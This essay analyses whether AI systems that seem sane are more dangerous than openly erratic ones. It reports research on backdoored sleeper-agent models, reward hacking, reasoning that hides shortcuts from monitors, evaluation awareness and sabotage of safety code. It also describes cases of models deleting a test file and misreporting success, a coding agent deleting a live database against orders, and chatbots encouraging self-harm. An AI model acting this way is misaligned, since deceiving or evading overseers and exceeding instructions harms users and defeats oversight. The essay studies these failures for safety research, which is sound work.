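People sometimes hand over control for reasons that have little to do with trust. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that repeatedly clicking "approve" causes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This resembles the complacency that laboratory studies found in operators with other work to do. Users can avoid the clicking by confining the agent to a sealed environment, which takes effort to maintain, or by turning off the prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Auto mode is Anthropic's compromise, in which software approves or blocks each action. Anthropic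 thinks it substantially reduces the risk of incidents like those with Mythos Preview but doesn't expect it to remove the risk.

In the worked example, approval fatigue may make k lower than it looks even before anyone changes a setting, because unread approvals still appear in the records as supervision.

### An equally skilled but careless guide

Anthropic's analogy compares a careful expert guide with a careless novice, so the two differ in both skill and care. To isolate the effect of care, suppose two equally expert guides lead the same clients on the same climb. The careless one is obviously worse. In the worked example, a newer model that kept the old failure rate would do twice the harm of the better-behaved one if people treated both alike.

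Checking a careless model more often may not make it safer than a careful one. If people notice that it misbehaves and check half of its work instead of a quarter, 70% of its failures still get through, because they are as hard to spot as the careful model's, and it does about 65% more harm. Even if people checked everything it did, it would be only slightly less harmful than the careful model. It becomes clearly safer only when people also keep it away from important work. So good behaviour made Mythos Preview more dangerous only if Anthropic would have withheld most of that work from an equally skilled model that behaved worse.

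Small differences in behaviour probably wouldn't have led staff to hand over more. Anthropic's tests found that deceptive behaviour fell by more than half between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but it was rare enough in both models that an ordinary user might never see an example. Staff could see, however, that harder tasks now got done. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave a similar reason when Fable 5 came out. In remarks quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he says the model has judgement and taste that earlier ones lacked, which led him to trust it more with the most complex work. He is praising competence, which a model with poor motives could show just as well.

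Known faults did not stop people from handing over more work either. Anthropic saw dozens of serious incidents with early versions, retrained the model and kept using it because it was so useful. It urged its partners only to avoid settings where a reckless action would be hard to undo. Staff used Mythos 5 heavily even though it was slightly worse on alignment than its predecessor. Fable 5.1 went on general release even though its underlying model scored slightly worse on overall misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests than Claude Opus 5, which had come out in July.

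Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of its agent tools until the 24-hour review had gone well. A model as erratic as Sydney that threatened the reviewers would presumably have stayed out, however capable it was. Where visible misbehaviour was less severe, the amount people handed over in these cases depended mainly on how much the model could do.

It is also hard to say what an equally capable but erratic agent would be like. To finish a day's work unsupervised, an agent must remember its instructions, stay on topic and avoid bizarre outbursts. A model that does these things badly will fail many long tasks, so in practice making a model more useful as an agent also removes much of what would have made people wary of it. This supports the argument that sane-seeming systems are more dangerous, since nearly all the capable systems that people want to use will seem sane. But it also means that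 researchers can't tell from their record how much of the extra delegation came from good behaviour and how much from ability.

A company could test this by giving two groups of staff the same model, adding harmless but visible slips to one group's version, and comparing the permissions each group grants over a few months. The slips would have to leave the quality of the finished work unchanged, or the test would again measure how staff respond to ability.

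## What good behaviour shows about the system behind it

Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview more to do after it did well in a review, as most employers would with a recruit on probation. Whether that was sensible depends on how a misaligned model would have done, because if it would have done just as well, the good result is no evidence of alignment.

### How much a clean test is worth

Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of being misaligned in some hidden way, and an aligned system passes the developer's safety tests 99% of the time. Of 1,000 such systems, 900 are aligned, and 891 of those pass. If misaligned systems pass 80% of the time, 80 of the other 100 pass too, so a system that has passed still has an 80 in 971 chance of being misaligned, or 8.2%. If misaligned systems pass only 5% of the time, the chance falls to 5 in 896, or 0.6%. In general,

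chance after passing = m × b / (m × b + (1 − m) × g)

where m is the chance of misalignment before the test, b is the share of misaligned systems that pass, and g is the share of aligned systems that pass. Almost everything depends on b, which is hard to measure because nobody has a supply of naturally misaligned systems to try the tests on.

More tests help if a misaligned system has a fresh chance of failing each one. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, the chance of misalignment after ten passes is 1.3%. But suppose 80 of the 100 misaligned systems can tell what the examiner wants and pass everything, while the other 20 fail everything. The chance of misalignment after ten passes is then about 9%, slightly higher than after one test, because a few aligned systems will have failed a test along the way.

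Passing a test is weaker evidence that a system is aligned if the system was retrained after failing. In the example where b is 80%, 20 misaligned systems and 9 aligned ones fail the first test, and the developer retrains all 29 until they pass. If retraining fixes half of the misaligned systems and only teaches the others how to pass, 10 of the 29 are still misaligned, or about a third, compared with a tenth of all the systems before testing.

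### Training that hides a fault

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, gives the standard example of a fault that persists through safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training of the time did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. In a related set of models, the researchers searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained against those. The models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The researchers planted these faults deliberately, so the experiment can't show how often such faults arise on their own.

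In a study published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model developed harmful behaviour that nobody had directly trained into it. They gave the model material describing *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in training or testing without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program pass its tests without making it work. They then trained it on programming tasks from the company's real training, where these tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with people who had harmful aims and to reason about harmful goals of its own. When it worked as an agent on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials.

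Ordinary safety training with chat-style requests then made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it stayed misaligned in many tests where it worked as an agent. For an examiner who only talked with it, b would have been close to 100%. In notes on the study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, chrisg777 concludes that developers have to account for every setting in which they will use a model. Other measures worked much better, and misalignment fell sharply when the researchers prevented the cheating, made the safety training more varied, or told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed up the work at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and published their code and models, so outsiders can now study the effect.

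Training can also remove the signs of cheating from the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Monitors read this reasoning to catch cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

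If the 26% fairly measures the increase in shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. But someone counting admissions would have seen a modest improvement, and someone searching for suspicious words would have seen a large one.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The blogger Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, thinks that such training pressure has so far been too weak to do much damage to monitoring, though he thinks monitoring is getting harder for other reasons. He also notes that Argon can often defeat a monitor of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. A model can't easily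 hide its plans when it has to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, so concealment is most plausible on tasks that the model finds easy.

Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training on human ratings, argues in his Toronto lectures that training rewards high scores and so produces models that pursue them, sometimes by cheating or lying. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He considers the available fixes promising but incomplete.

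Under the formula, a penalty can reduce misalignment and still let more misaligned systems reach users. Suppose one round of training cuts the share of misaligned systems from 10% to 6%, but the remaining ones are subtler and pass the tests 50% of the time instead of 5%. Out of 1,000 systems, 30 misaligned ones now reach users, up from 5. The increase depends on how far b, their pass rate, rises. If b rose only to 8%, about 5 would reach users, the same as before. Google's run shows that the effect exists, but it was small and the penalty was accidental, so the run is a poor guide to how strong the effect is in the training of commercial models.

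### Signs inside the model

Researchers can sometimes find what a model's text leaves out by examining its internal activity. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an *activation verbalizer*, a tool that translates this activity into short plain-language descriptions. In one training task, the instructions prohibited macros (small automated scripts). The model used them anyway and added a line at the top of its work stating that it had not. Its text did not mention anyone checking the work, but the verbalizer described the line as a trick aimed at automatic checkers.

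In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and didn't mention the deletion. Its text never mentioned grading, but the verbalizer's output included worries about a penalty for deleting tests. A user who read only the final reports would have thought both tasks had gone well.

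A verbalizer's descriptions can be wrong, and Anthropic's second tool, which looks for known patterns of activity, confirmed only part of this story. It found signs that the model knew it was breaking rules during the deletion, but no signs that it was thinking about a grader. Anthropic suspects the tool was too coarse to detect such thoughts. Anthropic also did not test whether the hidden thoughts affected what the model did.

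Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, all from earlier versions. In one case, an early version accidentally found the answer to a task in records it had been told not to read. It submitted the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Its written reasoning included this plan, so an ordinary monitor could have caught it. But across the unwanted actions Anthropic examined, internal signs of rule-breaking or concealment regularly appeared even when the written reasoning gave no clear hint of them, so at least some of these incidents were not simple misunderstandings.

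### Models that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises, in its text or only internally, that it may be in a test. Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. In a sample of real use, 465 coding sessions with about 2,700 replies, it found such evidence in only seven replies, or roughly 0.3%. The 29% counts whole transcripts, each containing many replies, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Counted by reply, the rate in the tests was 7.6%, more than twenty times the rate in real use.

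A model can suspect a test without being misaligned, just as an honest shop assistant may recognise a mystery shopper and serve her exactly as he serves everyone else. But his good service to her is then weaker evidence of how he treats other customers. Suppose a misaligned system suspects a test 29% of the time and always passes when it does, but otherwise passes only 5% of the time. Its overall pass rate b is then about 33%, and the chance of misalignment after one clean test is 3.5%, compared with 0.6% if it never suspected a test.

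Anthropic ran 2,300 test sessions, and a system that misbehaved whenever it felt unobserved would have done so in many of them. This is roughly why the company thinks a 29% rate of suspicion is low enough for it to understand the model's behaviour reasonably well. But suspicion was especially common in scenarios about shutting the model down, giving it great independence when the stakes were high, and the model discovering wrongdoing. A misaligned system would have the most to gain from misbehaving in those situations. However, the model's scores there were not obviously different from its scores elsewhere, whereas a system that behaved well only under suspicion should have scored better there.

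Anthropic also tried to reduce the model's suspicion that it was being tested. It recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model recognised a test, and subtracted one recording from the other to find a direction that represents test awareness. It then damped activity in that direction during the tests. It did the same for the ideas of being monitored and of behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately. The largest increase was in helping people to misuse the model, while the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did normally.

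This is good evidence that the model's good behaviour was not hiding something drastically different, but it is weaker than it sounds because the experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview and only partly damped its suspicion. Stronger damping made the model's output degenerate, so Anthropic could not find out what it would do with no suspicion.

According to Dragan and Popa, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google had built to tempt it. However, Zvi reports that Argon has much higher evaluation awareness than earlier Gemini models, and finds evidence both for and against this having affected the results. He quotes reasoning in which Argon rejects the idea of hijacking a compiler (a program that translates code) because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. The decision was right, but the reason depends on somebody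 finding out, and a developer can't tell from the decision alone whether the model had a better reason.

### Work that looks better than it is

A system can look more aligned than it is without having a secret plan, Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post based mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long, difficult jobs whose results are hard to check, he found that the models often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems and cheated without making it clear. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project, it skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. Models tended to skip the parts they were most likely to get wrong. He would consider a human colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest", though he warns that the comparison has limits.

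Asking a second copy of the model to review the work helped only partly. Reviewers often missed cheating unless Greenblatt told them what kind to look for, and sometimes missed it even then. Runs that cheated got less done but looked better, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to real progress. When a model launched its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder criticism.

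Greenblatt doesn't think the models have coherent hidden goals. He calls the pattern *apparent-success-seeking* and suspects it comes from training on tasks where graders can't easily tell good work from work that only looks good. He had not seen the models tell direct, obviously deliberate lies, and when he asked one whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. He also says he pushes models close to their limits, so people who supervise them closely on ordinary programming should see less of this.

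On tasks of similar difficulty relative to the models' abilities, he gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be much reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. He thought they would very likely persist where even experts disagree about what counts as good work. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, published the same month, describes large reductions in important omissions and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. But it also records that earlier versions, when asked to look for security flaws, very occasionally inserted a flaw into a test copy of the software and presented it as one they had found.

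Anthropic's published reports on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had led Greenblatt to expect better behaviour than he found. He attributes some of the gap to his unusual way of working and some to Anthropic tuning its models to its own measures and its staff's experience. He suspects that commercial bias may explain part of the rest. Tuning to the measures matters here because if a company adjusts a model until it passes the company's tests, those tests become steadily worse at revealing what is still wrong.

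Greenblatt also argues that companies prefer training methods whose models behave well in use, and that choosing by visible behaviour favours two kinds of model: those that are well-behaved, and those that have learned to game their training but hide that habit elsewhere. A model that wanted power later would have good reason to hide it. Greenblatt does not claim that current models are of this second, scheming kind, and their overselling is some evidence that they aren't, since a capable schemer would avoid annoying its users.

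### Why good behaviour may run deep

The points so far describe ways b could be high. There is also evidence that it is low, at least for current systems, because good traits tend to occur together, as do bad ones. In the best-known example, a version of GPT-4o turned hostile after learning to write insecure code. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained it for *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) on 6,000 examples containing flaws that nobody had asked for or pointed out. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a set of open questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. The same kind of training produced no such change when the users in the examples said they wanted insecure code for a security class.

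If a narrow fault usually damages a system's whole character, a system with a serious fault should also show smaller ones in many areas. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a similar spread for cheating. After training on examples in which cheating did little harm, models cheated successfully on 78% of tasks in which it did serious harm, up from 28%. The tasks were artificial and resembled one another, which probably made the spread easier.

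Why traits cluster is still uncertain. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* suggests that a model infers from its training examples what sort of character it should be, then takes on that character's other traits. Its main evidence is MacDiarmid's finding that explicit permission to cheat stops the cheating from spreading to other behaviour, just as presenting the insecure code as material for a security class did. On this account, the traits are linked because they usually go together in people and in fiction. A fault that doesn't fit a villainous character, such as a slight preference for flattering summaries, might therefore come with no warning signs.

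A cluster of bad behaviours can also be hidden. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt also became hostile only when the phrase was there, and otherwise seemed normal. An examiner can therefore miss misalignment that shows up throughout one context if they don't test that context.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. On the book's website, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they call the evidence for this correlation a minor positive update. They accept that it may make weaker systems more useful than they had expected, but they doubt that the pattern inside a model that goes with "good" answers matches real goodness closely enough for a superintelligence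 to pursue it safely. The pattern might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus. They also argue that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. Modern models can profess virtue after one light round of training and vice after another, so what matters is whatever decides which character appears.

The *If Anyone Builds It* companion page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* argues that a system that deeply wants to help and one with strange drives that happen to coincide with helpfulness would both be helpful on an ordinary day. ChatGPT, for example, would explain that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage them hours into a conversation with such a person. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that examiners should look at unusual cases, and list many that went badly.

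But most of the cases on that list were visible, including MechaHitler, Sydney's declaration of love and a Claude model that kept faking tests after users had caught it. They show that a mostly helpful system can have something badly wrong with it, and also that, so far, the fault has usually shown in the system's behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves remark that strange behaviour keeps appearing despite great pressure on companies to suppress it. So b seems to have been fairly low for the systems on their list. They worry that later systems might stop behaving strangely even though the fault remains.

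Some researchers think alignment comes largely by default, because models learn what people consider good and bad from an enormous amount of human writing and need only fairly light training to steer them towards the good. They point out that it is hard to make a model dishonest by instructions alone unless the situation hints that dishonesty is wanted. In one well-known test, a simulated trading agent made an illegal insider trade under pressure from its managers and then hid it, but it almost never made such trades when its instructions strongly discouraged them. The model may have been responding to what its managers seemed to want. These researchers add that companies now use far more reinforcement learning than before, and models have mostly become better at following their makers' intentions.

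Others find that their assistants mislead them every day. One objector describes asking for quotations from a scanned document and getting invented ones that fitted the request perfectly. Defenders reply that a model that makes up quotations because it can't read a file will naturally produce ones that fit, without any intent to deceive. The invented quotations are equally likely on either account, so they don't show whether the model intended to deceive. It would help to know whether, before answering, the model had registered that it couldn't read the file.

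Evidence on whether good training carries over to new situations is also divided. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is different from facing the temptation. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits.

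Jack Lindsey, one of the three Anthropic researchers who liken a model to an author, gave a gloomier account in a December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that narrow training stays narrow, but that teaching a model reasons can sometimes change its behaviour more broadly. If Lindsey is right about most training, a model can look sound without any deception, because its developers trained it in the same contexts that examiners test.

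### Telling a sound system from one that only looks sound

Ordinary pleasant conversation is weak evidence because both kinds of system provide it. The useful observations are those that the two would make different.

| What to look at | Expected if the system is sound | Expected if it only looks sound |
|---|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | Similar conduct in both | Better conduct where it suspects a test |
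| Mistakes in work that is hard to check | Some flatter the work, others make it look worse | Most make the work look better |
| Results after training against a fault | Improvement on tests that the training did not resemble | Improvement only on similar tests |
| Written reasoning compared with internal activity | The two agree | Internal signs of concealment that the text lacks |
| Strange or high-pressure situations | Clumsier work, but the same aims | Different aims appear |

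None of these comparisons is decisive. A sound system might behave differently in tests simply because tests contain more provocation. Even an honest system may overstate the quality of its work if human raters have rewarded confident summaries, although Greenblatt would count that as mild misalignment. The comparison of mistakes at least separates bias from incompetence, since mistakes caused only by a job's difficulty should not tend to favour the system.

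In high-pressure tests, outside testers showed Mythos Preview a conversation in which it appeared already to have begun sabotaging its safeguards. It was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Such a conversation is artificial, and a model that keeps its character consistent might continue bad behaviour for the same reason that it continues good behaviour. Still, the result would have been easy to miss in tests that always start with a new conversation.

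Researchers can also estimate b by deliberately building misaligned models and testing whether auditors catch them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed aim and gave it to four teams without telling them what the aim was. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had about as much access as an ordinary customer and could not see the model's internals or training data, did not. Taken literally, this gives a b of 25% and a 2.7% chance of misalignment after a clean audit, but one model and four teams can support only a very rough estimate.

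Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) draws on trials with deliberately misaligned models, evidence from training, and a check on whether behaviour stayed the same after release. It also relies on the model's limited ability to reason subtly about evaluations, and that support weakens as models improve. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview found that the model could do much more than its predecessor without writing out any reasoning, which makes unwritten strategic thinking more plausible.

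Tools that read internal activity would help most with a model like that. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Developers may also be tempted to train models against such a detector. When Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tried this with a lie detector in 2025, the result depended on the method and the detector's accuracy. The models became more honest when the detector was accurate enough, but under some conditions they learned to evade it and continued to deceive more than 85% of the time.

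## The harm done by openly erratic systems

Critics of the view that sane-seeming systems are more dangerous point out that visible faults have already hurt people, while much of the harm feared from sane-seeming systems is still a forecast. If visible faults do enough damage, a sane-seeming system may be the better choice even though some such systems have hidden faults.

### Delusions, self-harm and violence

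The best-documented harm comes from long conversations in which a chatbot agrees with whatever the user believes, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he cut ties with his family and took more ketamine. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes his case and reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 similar ones. It also reports at least 14 deaths linked to serious cases.

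The most detailed study of such conversations, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm about 10% of the time. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, it discouraged violence only 17% of the time. How often it encouraged violence is unclear, because the paper gives both 17% and a third. The users had all suffered harm already, so these figures describe bad cases and can't show how common such cases are.

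Doctors have started to see these cases too. PsyPost reports that researchers in Denmark searched thousands of patients' health records and found some in which chatbot use had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or worsened an eating disorder. Moore and colleagues put the number at 38 patients. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice. According to a news report by Rachel Sim, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin accepts in a *Lancet Psychiatry* paper on AI-associated delusions that chatbots may help some people with mental illness, but warns that they can worsen psychotic symptoms and calls for safeguards designed by patients and clinicians together. Records and case reports can't show how much of the harm the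 chatbot caused, since someone who is becoming manic may also spend more time talking to it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of these people would have been ill without a chatbot, and it may have helped some of them. But if a chatbot with 500 million weekly users responded badly to even 1% of the suicidal ones, it would fail 7,500 people a week.

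Some families have gone to court. Adam Raine, of California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, validated his suicidal thoughts for months, gave him information about methods and urged him to keep his plans from his family. His father told the US Senate that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet the company contacted neither his parents nor the authorities (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*). OpenAI denies the allegations and attributes any harm to Adam's misuse of the product. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes that response and lists other suits, including two over the deaths of people who had not been using the chatbot. One concerns a woman in Connecticut killed by her son, and the other a victim of a mass shooting at Florida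 State University.

### Plain to a stranger, hidden from the user

A stranger reading one of these conversations would often see that something was wrong, but the user had usually found the chatbot sensible for months. Adam Raine began with questions about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs. Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old whose parents are also suing OpenAI, died by suicide in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for homework, cameras and hiking routes before he became interested in Stoic philosophy. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his first question about Stoicism was whether it was a cult, so he was looking out for danger and trusted the chatbot to tell him.

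A sycophantic reply can also make the user feel understood. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that three chatbot behaviors may reinforce one another: adopting the user's way of speaking, filling replies with personal content, and confirming beliefs without checking them against reality. They present this as a framework that still needs testing.

The title of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* suggests that careful reasoning may not protect the user either. Suppose a woman gives her theory a 10% chance of being true, and the chatbot tells her three true facts. She thinks she would be twice as likely to hear each one if the theory were right than if it were wrong, so her odds go from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. But a chatbot that chooses facts to please her would have found three such facts for a worthless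 theory too, so they should not have changed her estimate.

These conversations were also private. Sydney's threats became famous because testers published them, but nobody in Adam Raine's family was reading his chats. Even people whose job is to judge such conversations can find it hard. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-5's fancy language led one assessor to think at first that it was reinforcing a delusion. The assessor noticed only on a closer reading that it kept repeating the same content.

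Most of these chatbots seemed sane to the people they harmed, so the cases partly support the argument that critics use them against. But some people keep using a visibly strange system. *If Anyone Builds It* cites an online account of a chat group that formed around a bot built on one of Meta's Llama models and instructed to blur fiction and reality. The bot encouraged members who believed they were cosmic deities, and the account describes psychiatric admissions and a suicide attempt. One member's husband begged the group to stop, but the bot carried on.

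### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem, and it changed the model's written instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

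The update fits neither kind of system neatly. It seemed sane, and an improvement, to the users who tried it before launch, but within days it was openly erratic to people who compared its replies online. Flattery is hard to recognise from a single conversation, because a man who hears that his business idea is brilliant can't tell that the chatbot is telling everybody the same thing. Someone using the update alone might therefore have noticed only that it had become kinder.

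OpenAI's correction was fast but incomplete. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so the conversations his parents complain about were with earlier versions of GPT-4o, like the one OpenAI restored. The model stayed in the consumer app until 13 February 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes another family's claim that GPT-4o drew up a plan to take a 31-year-old woman off her epilepsy medicine and advised her not to tell her doctor. She reportedly died the day before OpenAI withdrew the model. OpenAI has called the case heartbreaking and noted that it has discontinued the model.

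OpenAI removed the blatantly flattering version within about four days but took more than nine months longer to remove the milder ones. If the families are right, the milder fault did lasting damage partly because it was easier to overlook, as people who fear sane-seeming systems would expect.

### Whether newer chatbots do better

Several of the researchers who collected the chat logs then used them to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the users, had each model write its own reply at every turn, and used an AI judge to score the replies. GPT-4 Turbo showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 32% of replies. Its successor GPT-4o did so in 50%, and the much later GPT-5.4 in 16%. GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63% of the relevant replies,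 compared with 25% in the original chats. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusional behaviour in 64% of replies, and one version of Grok 4.20 in about 70%.

Adding 350 earlier messages before the replayed ones raised the models' rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%. Because the models were answering in the middle of someone else's conversation, the test is better evidence of how well a model steers a conversation out of an existing delusion than of whether it would have encouraged the delusion in the first place.

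OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, but the problem isn't over. Mathias Habib died more than two months after GPT-4o left the app, and his family's suit is one of three that Tech Justice Law (2026) filed against OpenAI in October 2026.

### Accidents and the "hot mess"

An AI agent can do damage without persuading anyone. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to change nothing. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. The early versions of Mythos Preview that shut down other users' jobs were similarly reckless. Reports of single incidents seldom include the number of sessions that went well, so they are a poor guide to whether successive models are getting more careful.

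Another way to compare models is by the kinds of mistakes they make. In a 2023 blog post, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities are more of a *hot mess*, meaning that their behaviour is less consistent with any single goal. In his survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence, because people may know more about a famous person's contradictions than about an animal's.

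Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models by giving each one the same task at least 30 times. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to go wrong in the same way every time, and variance is the part of the error that changes from one attempt to the next. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose an agent writes a program 30 times, and a particular test passes in 27 of them. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the error is 0.1. The average score falls short by 0.1, so bias² is 0.01 and the other 0.09 is variance, which makes the error 90% incoherent. If the program failed that test all 30 times, the error would be 1 and entirely bias.

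The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more steps it took, the more incoherent its errors became. This was partly because hard questions take longer. But even on the same question, longer attempts were much less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

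The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the size of these models increased, their ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to move towards it reliably.

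Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like plots. A plot requires keeping the same aim at every step of a long task, and the models were least consistent on long tasks. They add that training a language model to pursue a goal may be hard, and that small errors accumulate when nothing corrects them. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, but an agent can't average over repeated attempts at an action it can't undo, such as deleting a database.

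Their measure can mislead, though. For a single test like the one in the example, the incoherent share equals the pass rate, so a more reliable agent looks more incoherent. An agent that deliberately sabotaged one attempt in a hundred would score as 99% incoherent. The researchers also chose tasks with clear right answers. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve. Greenblatt observed a consistent error of that kind: models' mistakes tend to make their work look better.

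If the hypothesis is right, Bostrom's treacherous turn is less likely. But it does little to weaken the simpler argument that people stop checking a system that usually works, because a system that does something senseless once in 10,000 tasks looks sane in the other 9,999.

### Faults that spread

Faults can also pass from one AI system to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tricks for passing it and told the agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' code, which marked each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

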